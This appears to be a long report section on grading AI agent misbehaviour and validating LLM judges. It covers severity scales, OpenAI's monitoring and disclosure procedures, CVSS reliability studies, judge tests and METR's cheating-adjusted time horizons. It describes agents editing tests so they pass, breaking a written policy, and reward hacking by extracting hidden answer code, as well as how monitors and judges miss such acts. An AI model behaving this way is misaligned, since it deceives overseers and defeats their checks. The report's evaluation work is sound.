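The agent that changed a test to make it pass can illustrate three common designs for classifying severity. The function being tested should return the number of months in a year but returns 10. In the first version of the example, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and nobody uses the code.

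In the second version, the agent works on a live payment system that releases new code as soon as its tests pass. The system uses the function to divide annual fees into monthly payments, so customers with a £120 annual fee pay £12 a month instead of £10. The company bills 5,000 of them before anyone notices, overcharging them by £10,000 in total. It can refund the money, but some customers have already paid overdraft fees.

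A single anchored scale has a written description, or anchor, for each level. An invented scale might have these four:

1. The behaviour had no effect outside the test.
2. It reached a user or an outside system but caused no harm.
3. It caused harm that someone can put right.
4. It caused lasting or life-threatening harm.

The sandbox run is level 1 and the live run is level 3, perhaps with some argument about the overdraft fees.

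With a matrix, the reviewer judges how likely harm is and how bad it would be, then reads the level from a table.

| | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Major harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Likely | Medium | High | High |

The live run is rated high because moderate harm was likely and did happen. The rating for the sandbox run depends on whether the reviewer is estimating harm from that run or harm after release. Harm from the run itself was very unlikely, so on that basis it is rated low. But if customers will use the agent on systems like the payment system, moderate harm is likely after release, and the sandbox run is rated high too.

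The third design is a score computed from components. In this invented example, reviewers give each component 0 to 3 points. A total of 0 to 5 is low severity, 6 to 11 is medium and 12 to 18 is high.

| Component | Sandbox | Live payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 0 | 2 |
| Potential harm | 2 | 2 |
| Reach | 0 | 2 |
| Difficulty of undoing it | 0 | 1 |
| Lack of authorisation | 1 | 1 |
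| Concealment | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 (low) | 10 (medium) |

The designs differ most in how they classify the sandbox run. The agent did the same thing in both places, and only the sandbox prevented harm. Scales based on actual harm have a serious weakness here, because nearly every behaviour in a well-built sandbox will be level 1. A matrix can avoid the problem, but the reviewer then has to estimate how customers will use the agent, which the transcript doesn't show.

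The score has other weaknesses. Reviewers A and B disagree about whether the vague instruction allowed the edit. If A gives 2 points for lack of authorisation instead of 1, the sandbox total rises to 6 and the run becomes medium. A high score on one component can also offset a low score on another. Suppose an agent openly follows an authorised instruction and one person dies. Actual harm, potential harm and difficulty of undoing the harm each get 3 points and reach gets 1, for a total of 10, the same as for the billing error.

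A team could fix the score by adding a rule that automatically rates any death as high, although this would bring back an anchored scale for the worst cases. It could also record actual and potential harm as separate levels. The sandbox run would then be rated "no harm, high potential", which is more informative than any single level in the example.

### OpenAI's levels and escalation rules

OpenAI's technical report gives more detail about how staff should respond to severe behaviour than about what makes behaviour severe.

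| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A monitor identifies concerning activity | Notify security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes |
| The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary | Page staff at any hour, and pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Misalignment crosses a severity threshold during training | Contain it immediately, reduce it during the run, or reduce it before the next run |

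For training, the report does not state which behaviour leads to which of the three responses. In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing a wider set of severity-based triggers. These would cover attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to defeat another company's security controls. OpenAI said the triggers would define which behaviours staff must escalate and the response at each level.

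OpenAI had used severity levels before the attack. In March 2026 it described a monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes after they ended and gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the monitor had checked tens of millions of transcripts over five months. None reached the highest level. About 1,000 reached a moderate level that required human review, and many of these came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

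The zero offered limited reassurance because OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal coding, while the Hugging Face attack began in a research evaluation. OpenAI now estimates that its expanded monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

Other OpenAI documents use similar words for different things. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an incident response plan with procedures for determining severity, but doesn't list the levels. It defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both thresholds are too high to help a reviewer choose between two levels for an edited test. The companies'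 risk tiers don't help either, because they describe what a model can do. A model can reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability without having misbehaved in any particular transcript.

In early September 2026, OpenAI said that within weeks it would share a framework for disclosing misalignment, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

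| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed timetable |

These tracks depend mainly on how much investigation a case needs, not on how severe it is. A serious case with obvious facts could be public within six days, while a trivial but puzzling one could take longer. Track and severity still overlap, since complex cases may involve harm to outsiders. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

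The decision to publish a case also remains a matter of judgement. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs more investigation, and OpenAI plans to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Published reports will describe what happened, how OpenAI discovered it and any harm, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, so readers will have some basis for grading the case themselves.

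The category of a case can affect the response as much as its severity does. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated an episode involving a wiki as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, but handled the Hugging Face attack under its security incident procedure. If the two categories have different procedures, a reviewer's choice of category may determine who hears about a case before anyone grades its severity.

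### How consistently people grade severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), long used in software security, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An evaluator chooses values for eight components, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and how much it threatens confidential data. A formula then computes the score from these values. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

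Changing one input to the score can change the severity level. For example, an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw easily over a network without an account, with limited damage to confidentiality and integrity but effects that spread to other components. Under the version 3.1 formula, this flaw scores 6.1 (medium) if the attack requires action by a user, such as clicking a link, and 7.2 (high) if it doesn't.

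Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw. They were inconsistent about whether an attack required user action, how the attacker gained access and whether the damage spread beyond the affected component. When 59 of the users scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings.

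That figure is the share of people who changed at least one rating, not the share of ratings that changed. The researchers had planned four flaws per person, so someone may have changed only one rating out of four. If each rating had the same independent chance of changing, a chance of about 25% would lead 68% of people to change at least one. Even so, 25% is a lot, given that the flaws and the system stayed the same and each person was compared only with themselves.

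Wunder and colleagues found that errors were more closely related to difficult components of CVSS than to users' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% had never read. The problem therefore seemed to lie more in the system than in its users. In their survey, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Even a rough score can help a company decide which flaws to examine first.

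Studies have found different levels of agreement between people grading patient harm. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Korean nurses using a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for its duration. The researchers suggest that a lack of training may explain this low agreement. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers graded harm in 101 patient reports, drawn from a sample of 35 complaints, and reached a weighted kappa of 0.63.

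The two coefficients are not directly comparable, although the second is much higher. Weighted kappa gives credit for near agreement, and the researchers excluded reports with too little information about harm. Evaluators could similarly improve their agreement by leaving out transcripts with unclear consequences, but those may be the ones they most need to grade.

People can also agree about what went wrong but disagree about whether it did any harm. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* compared the judgements of general practitioners with those of the study team on 335 cases. The two agreed in 69.0% of cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, with a kappa of 0.37. The general practitioners often judged that there was harm where the study team saw poor care that had caused none. Someone reviewing a transcript could similarly confuse a bad action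 with a bad outcome. Separate severity components for authorisation and actual harm would help to prevent this.

### What transfers to AI behaviour

CVSS shows that evaluators can disagree about the inputs to a score as well as the score itself. A precise formula doesn't help if two people can't agree on whether an agent had permission. If Wunder and colleagues are right about the cause, clearer definitions and worked examples will help more than hiring experienced reviewers. The nursing researchers' explanation may also be right, since people need training to apply even clear definitions consistently.

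Missing context is another problem the fields share. Before their main study, Wunder and colleagues found that experts struggled to grade the impact of a flaw without knowing how people used the software. Reviewers of sandbox transcripts have the same difficulty. In the ambulance study that used the medication index, crews often cared for patients too briefly to know whether an error had harmed them. The researchers expanded category C to include these cases and then counted the category as harm. A sandbox transcript may also end before the consequences appear, and a separate "unknown" label would be safer for such cases than either "harm" or "no harm".

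Other parts of CVSS transfer poorly to agents. It grades flaws that an attacker could exploit, but an agent can cause harm without an attacker. None of its eight components covers whether the agent misled its user or went beyond a vague instruction. A software flaw also stays in a program until someone fixes it, while an agent may edit a test in one run and not in the next. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which covers software vulnerabilities, excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks and directs people to report it separately.

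The organisation that maintains CVSS warns that the score measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. The same warning applies to AI behaviour. A highly severe behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 10,000 is still highly severe, but the developer needs both the severity level and the rate to judge the risk. A matrix conveniently combines the two in one grade, but multiplying that grade by the rate counts likelihood twice.

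### Averaging the levels

Severity levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced, so their order alone can't justify averaging them. Suppose one model has 90 runs at level 2 of the anchored scale above, and another has 60 runs at level 1 and 30 at level 4. Both average 2.0, although only the second caused lasting or life-threatening harm. If the team had numbered the levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, the averages would be 10 and 334, even though the levels would be in the same order.

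An average severity level loses information, as any summary does, but a rise in it can be a useful warning if the team has given reasons for the distances between levels, for instance by deciding how many level 2 cases would be as bad as one level 3 case. Otherwise, the team can report the number of runs at each level, or the share at or above a chosen level.

Computed scores have the same weakness in a less obvious form. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier critics who objected that nobody had justified the CVSS formula empirically or theoretically. Adding the points in the invented score assumes that one step of concealment is as bad as one step of actual harm, which is a choice a team might defend but not something it has measured.

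### Graders who know what a level will trigger

A reviewer who knows that level 4 stops a training run may choose level 3 when in doubt, especially if colleagues have worked on the run for months. A worried reviewer may also raise a grade to level 4 because nobody responds to level 3. In both cases, the grade partly reflects what the reviewer wants to happen next.

Hiding the consequences would reduce this pressure, but reviewers usually learn them, and a person who handles urgent alerts has to know which ones are urgent. Consequences can also make a vague level clearer, since "serious enough to wake someone" may mean more to a reviewer than "major". A better arrangement is to have one person grade the components from the transcript and another apply the rule that sets the response. The first person can still guess the response, but can change it only by altering a specific claim about harm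 or permission, which a colleague can check.

OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts also limits discretion, because staff must pause the activity if they can't determine within 30 minutes whether the alert is false. But the rule applies only once an alert has received the highest grade, and a small change in that grade's definition could exclude many cases.

A team can test whether knowing what each severity level triggers influences its graders by giving the same transcripts to two groups and telling only one group what the levels trigger. It can also look for a sudden increase in grades just below the level that requires a pause. Such an increase could also mean that the model has improved, so the team should have reviewers regrade some older transcripts. If the new grades are lower than the original ones, the graders' standards have changed.

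## Can a language model do the labelling?

A language model can label transcripts much faster and more cheaply than people can. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Sungbin Im had an LLM judge label 2,160 customer-service runs for $5.10. But Im found that such labels can be badly wrong, so a team that wants to use a judge first has to check it on the kind of transcript and behaviour it will label.

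### Building the judge

Building the judge is the fifth of the seven steps that Dubois and colleagues describe. The team first decides how much of a transcript the judge will read at once. A judge can spot a timed-out tool in a single tool result, but it needs the whole run to see whether an agent contradicted itself. Language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs, so Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting long transcripts or removing irrelevant messages. Doing so can remove context that the judge needs, such as the user's vague instruction in the test-editing run.

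The judge then needs a rubric that defines every category or level. On a refusal scale from 0 to 3, 1 could mean a soft refusal with a partial answer and 2 a clear refusal with an explanation. Dubois and colleagues advise putting everything that affects the correct label in the rubric and using the prompt only for procedure, such as the answer format. A team might find that its judge flags harmless edits to comments in test files, and add an exception only to the prompt. The judge and the human reviewers would then follow different rules, so comparing their labels would no longer show how well the judge applies the rubric.

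Judges also make mistakes that people would not. They sometimes carry out the task in a transcript instead of labelling the transcript, or refuse to analyse it. Dubois and colleagues built a judge to find refusals in the Cybench security puzzles. It sometimes carried on with the test it was supposed to grade, until they made the context clearer in the prompt. They recommend marking clearly where the transcript begins and ends.

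The judge should cite the relevant passages, and it should write its explanation before it gives a label. Explaining first can improve the reasoning behind the label and expose confusing instructions, though it helps less with models that already reason before they answer. The explanation can still be false, as when o4-mini overlooked an agent's altered clock.

The team tries the judge on small batches, reads its mistakes and revises the rubric, taking care not to tailor it to a few transcripts. The team should also run the judge several times on the same transcripts, because labels that change between runs suggest an unclear rubric or prompt.

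### Checking the judge against people

In the sixth step, the team runs the judge, draws a stratified sample from the results, has people label the sample without seeing the judge's labels, and compares the two sets of labels. The sample should include every category in the rubric, cases the judge labelled with low confidence, and transcripts it did not flag. If a category is too rare to sample, Dubois and colleagues suggest collecting more data or using synthetic examples. For synthetic examples, they point to a tool for testing judges from the research organisation RAND, which Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Judge Reliability Harness*.

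Three measures are common for yes-or-no labels. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. F1 combines the two in one number, with 1 as a perfect score. Precision and F1 depend on how common the behaviour is in the sample, and a stratified sample usually contains a much higher share of violations than an ordinary batch. A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of benign transcripts in both would therefore usually have higher precision and F1 on the stratified sample.

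| | Validation set | Ordinary batch |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
| Benign transcripts | 100 | 9,900 |
| Violations flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Benign transcripts flagged | 5 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The judge is equally good in both columns. A team that publishes only the F1 of 0.92 could lead readers to think that nearly all flags in ordinary use will be correct. If it also publishes the recall and the false positive rate, readers can work out what to expect from any mix of transcripts, and an analyst can correct a reported rate for the judge's errors.

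On a validation set of 400 transcripts, the refusal judge had an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent refused, and it chose the right one of four categories in 99.0% of cases. However, only one researcher had labelled the set, and the researchers compared the judge with the same set again after broadening the definition of indirect refusal. A score from that second comparison could be too high because they had already used the set to improve the rubric, so a fresh set would have been a fairer test.

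Two models can respond differently to the same rubric and prompt, so Dubois and colleagues tell teams to validate the judge again whenever they change its model. Readers therefore need to know which model a score belongs to. In the refusal example, Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the judge they validated but attribute the scores to Claude Sonnet 4.

### A judge that passed forbidden actions

AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025) was an early comparison of LLM judges with experts on agent transcripts. According to Im, reviewers labelled 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents for success, side effects and repetition, and the researchers scored 12 LLM judges against these labels. The researchers also found that the benchmarks' built-in rule-based scoring under-reported success. The agents had no policy document to follow, so the study did not test how well judges detect policy violations.

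Im tested this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. A written policy limits what the agent may do. In one run, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The policy does not allow this, but the agent does it anyway, and the conversation ends politely.

Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 90 tasks, for a total of 24 runs per task, and Im scored every run in four ways.

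| Method | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | The final database and the required actions, compared with a reference answer |
| LLM judge | The conversation and tool calls |
| LLM judge with policy | The same, plus the policy document |
| Rule-based check | Whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one happened |

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, assessed each run twice, and a run passed if either verdict was a pass. It passed the run with the cancelled reservation, although the benchmark's scoring and the rule-based check both failed it.

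The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of the 2,160 runs but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. Because the judge passed almost every run, chance agreement inflates both percentages. Passing every run would have matched the benchmark 53.4% of the time, and Cohen's kappa between the judge and the benchmark, calculated from Im's counts, is only about 0.07.

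The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs. The colleague, a product manager, had not helped design the study. Im chose the sample partly to cover different patterns of disagreement among the automated methods, then weighted the results to represent the full set. The annotators saw the policy, the whole transcript and the database changes, but not the agent's model, the reference answer or any automated verdict. They answered three questions about each run.

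| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Did it comply with the policy? (second attempt) | 74.2% | 0.31 |
| Was it right to change the data, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.48 |

The second attempt followed a plan made in advance. The annotators met once and decided to judge compliance by the state of affairs at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected its mistake would count as compliant. They then relabelled all 120 runs separately. Raw agreement rose, but kappa did not, because both annotators now called more runs compliant, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1 rose from 0.32 to 0.60, so whether the meeting helped depends on which coefficient is used. Under the new criterion, the label also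 no longer shows whether an agent broke the policy along the way.

After this, the annotators still disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs. They settled all 62 in a meeting, although they could have left cases unresolved. They wrote down a reason for each decision and kept the original labels. Im recalculated the results using only labels on which the two annotators had agreed independently, and the main conclusions held. Only the ranking of the methods on policy compliance changed, so Im draws no conclusion from that ranking.

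The next table gives the weighted share of runs in which each method matched the final human labels. For comparison, it includes a rule that always answers "yes".

| Method | Handled correctly | Complied with policy | Right about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
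| Rule-based check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The judge was barely more accurate than always answering yes. When asked whether the agent had handled the request correctly, it wrongly passed 39.9% of runs and wrongly failed only 1.8%. No method beat always answering yes on policy compliance, but the annotators' labels were also least reliable on that question.

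In 11 of the runs, the annotators confirmed that the agent had changed data it should have left alone. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Its input had omitted the ends of long tool results and the middle of long transcripts, so Im tried again with complete transcripts. This time the judge passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. Im also gave the complete transcripts to two stronger models.

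| Judge | Forbidden actions passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden action once it had the policy, but it also flagged most of the runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. A team using it would have to read dozens of false alarms to find the 11 real cases.

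The rule-based check also caught all 11 and failed only 2 of the 55 correct runs. Catching all 11 is unsurprising, because Im counted a run among them only if the task called for no change and the agent made one, which is exactly what the check tests for. It caught 24 of all 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had decided wrongly about changing data. In most of the others, the agent made a change that the task did call for but got its content or timing wrong. The check is still worth having because it costs almost nothing to run and catches a type of failure that the judges usually missed, but someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

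With only 11 cases, a judge that passed all of them might pass only about three-quarters of such actions in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeated runs of the same task make the estimate even less certain. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked for the same company. GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, judged the full set, while the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol judged only the 120 labelled runs. All the judges were OpenAI models.

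Im advises teams not to decide a release on an unvalidated judge's score alone, and the evidence supports that advice well. The evidence against judges in general is weaker, because Im used a fixed prompt and did not tune it to the human labels.

### Experts set the standards and judges apply them

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a way of building judges in which much more work goes into the standards. In interviews, senior experts assess the same AI outputs and explain their reasoning. A small group turns the explanations into written standards, with a rating scale for each, and refines them on concrete examples. Other experts then apply the standards independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If experts still differ for good reasons, a larger group decides, by vote if necessary.

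Engineers wait until then before tuning a judge to reproduce the experts' labels. The standards stay fixed during tuning, so the engineers cannot improve the judge's score by redefining a label. They use ordinary code for steps that need no judgement, such as adding up scores.

The researchers tried the method on AI answers to questions about news and politics. They tested the judges on roughly 100 to 160 items per label, none of which they had used for tuning.

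| Label | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These judges match the experts well. But the two columns measure different things, so the second row doesn't mean the judge was better than the experts. The F1 values also give more weight to common categories. If every category counts equally, the value for type of source falls from 0.81 to 0.75.

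Goldfarb and colleagues also had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, write their own rubrics from a short description of the task. The expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts at picking out bad sources, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The researchers conclude that a capable model can't make up for missing expert guidance. But the two agents had no expert labels to learn from and only one chance to revise, so labelled examples alone might have closed much of the gap. Even the expert-guided judge's scores for an answer's overall sourcing had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

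The researchers were testing a method they had developed themselves at Forum AI. Judging a news answer is also simpler than judging a long agent transcript. However, METR's judges caught most of the reward hacking in MALT, and an LLM judge matched the experts in at least 85% of Mao and colleagues' runs.

Dividing the work between experts and a model judge should still be useful for agents. For the test-editing run, experts would decide whether an agent needs explicit permission to change a test, and the judge would apply their decision to thousands of runs. The judge can't reliably make that decision if the experts haven't. Im's annotators read the same policy and still often disagreed about compliance, so no judge could have matched both of them in those cases.

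### Deciding whether a judge is good enough

Goldfarb and colleagues set a target F1 of 0.70, but another team could reasonably choose a different figure. A fixed target also doesn't adjust for how hard the items are to label. If reviewers often disagree, even a careful person will not match the reference labels every time. Two statistical methods account for this by comparing the judge with individual people.

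The UK AI Security Institute's method comes from Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*. It treats a score as the sum of several effects:

underlying score = average + effect of the grader + effect of the model being graded

The grader effect shows whether the judge scores more harshly or leniently than a person, and the model effect shows how good the model's answers are. Cut-off points convert the underlying score into a grade, for example from 1 to 10. The method estimates the effects and cut-off points together and gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so a team can use the same data to compare two models and check its judge. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the method also works for yes-or-no labels and counts.

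A team can decide in advance how large a difference between the model judge's average score and the human average would matter. If the whole range of plausible values for the difference is smaller than that, the team can treat the two averages as equivalent. A judge that was too harsh on half the transcripts and too lenient on the rest could pass this test while getting nearly every transcript wrong, so the team should also check for differences on individual transcripts.

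The method can also separate a consistent bias from random error. Suppose a reviewer gives four answers scores of 9, 7, 6 and 4, and a judge gives them 7, 5, 4 and 2. The judge is always two points lower, so the team can correct its scores. The team could not do this if the judge's scores were unpredictably too high or too low. In one example in *Skewed Score*, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average bias. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but give no evidence about how reliable real judges are.

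Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 items. The team leaves out one reviewer and checks, for each item, whether that reviewer or the LLM judge agrees better with the remaining reviewers. It then repeats this for every other reviewer.

In an invented example with 100 transcripts, the judge is closer to the remaining reviewers than reviewer A on 12, A is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well as A on 92 transcripts, and A does at least as well as the judge on 88. A lead of four could easily be due to chance. Because judges are cheaper than people, the test gives the judge an allowance, which the team chooses. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the judge clearly passes against A. The judge may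 replace a reviewer if it passes against at least half of the reviewers, after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues say a team can require more than half when the stakes are high.

One study tested six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one of the 24 combinations passed. A suitable judge therefore often existed, but a team that picked one without testing might well have chosen badly.

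This test requires the same group of people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how far agreement falls. By default, the judge passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, rises by no more than 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.70, alpha may fall to 0.67. The procedure repeats the sampling many times to make sure that a pass is not just luck.

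Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95. Results depended strongly on the dataset, so a judge's success on one task is little reason to trust it on another. The researchers recommend using the test only if alpha among the human reviewers is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for the judge to preserve.

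The difference between the two tests matters when violations are rare. Suppose three reviewers all spot the only two violations among 100 transcripts, and each also wrongly flags five benign transcripts that the other two label correctly. A judge that calls everything benign does better than reviewer A on A's five mistakes and worse only on the two violations. With an allowance of 10 points, it passes the first test against all three reviewers, though it finds neither violation. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of that test for unbalanced labels. The newer test would reject this judge because adding its labels raises disagreement from about 0.77 to 0.90, an increase of 17%.

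Neither test would have worked with Im's labels, since both need at least three reviewers. Passing either test also doesn't show that a judge is safe to rely on, because a judge can be as good as a typical reviewer and still miss a type of violation that typical reviewers miss.

### Mistakes that related models share

Dubois and colleagues suggest running several judges and comparing their answers, as CAISI did in its search for cheating. This works best when the judges' mistakes are independent, as with votes among people. If three judges each miss 20% of violations independently, a majority vote misses about 10%. If they all miss the same violations, the vote still misses 20%, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal the misses because the judges agree.

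Im's results look more like the second case. Given complete transcripts but not the policy, GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 of the 11 forbidden actions and GPT-4.1 passed 9, so both passed at least eight of the same actions. A team using both as a panel would have seen them agree on most of these runs and might have taken that agreement as confirmation that the labels were correct.

Judges may also give higher grades to outputs from their own model family. AISI says some studies have found this tendency, and Dev and colleagues list self-preference among the known problems with judges. In Im's study, the agents, the simulated customers and the judges were all OpenAI models. Family preference might explain some of the judges' leniency, but there is no way to tell without a judge from another company.

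*Skewed Score* shows how a team can check whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Two judges from different families each grade answers from both families. If judge A scores family A's answers three points higher than family B's, and judge B scores them equally, at least one judge is probably biased, and human scores can help show which. If people rate family A's answers one or two points higher, each judge seems to favour its own family's answers. If people see no difference, probably only judge A is biased.

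Using a judge from another developer should reduce this kind of favouritism, but it may not remove shared mistakes, because models from different companies can learn from much of the same text. A team can look for such mistakes by having people read some of the transcripts that every judge called benign, and by checking records that don't depend on a model's judgement. For example, Im's rule-based check could flag the cancelled reservation because the database recorded the cancellation, regardless of how politely the conversation ended.

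## How do labelling choices change the result that decision-makers see?

After reviewers and judges have labelled the runs, an analyst still has to decide how to count the labels. In METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, this decision changed the main result by a factor of more than 20. The result was a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software, so it calculated the time horizon in three ways.

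| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals more than two and a half years of progress. Other choices in the method matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*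 (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

### How cheating labels change a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR measured the task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeeded. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

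Before fitting the curve, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. For these tasks, METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

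Two invented tasks, each of which takes a person 20 hours, show how the three treatments work.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 1 | 0 |
| Honest failures | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with cheating | 3 | 6 |
| Success rate if cheating counts as failure | 17% | 0% |
| Success rate if those runs are discarded | 33% | No data |
| Success rate if cheating counts as success | 67% | 100% |

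Discarding the runs removes task 2 altogether, and METR lost all its data on several long tasks this way. Those tasks were especially informative because METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, as the journalist Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few to show where its ability ended, so its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. With even fewer long tasks, METR's curve for GPT-5.6 Sol could cross 50% almost anywhere, so that model's interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

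Discarding runs where the agent cheated can also bias the result. If agents cheat mostly when they can't solve a task honestly, most of the discarded runs would have been failures without the cheating, and the remaining runs make the agent look more capable than it is.

Counting cheating as failure can understate an agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a passing score by any means, which does little to help someone who wants to know whether the agent can write software. All three treatments also count undetected cheating as success, so even the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high.

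METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It regards its tasks as unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours, and two of the figures are far above that. It also believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the summary containing this conclusion before publication. METR based the conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A decision-maker could therefore use the conclusion, but should not treat 11.3 hours as the evidence for it.

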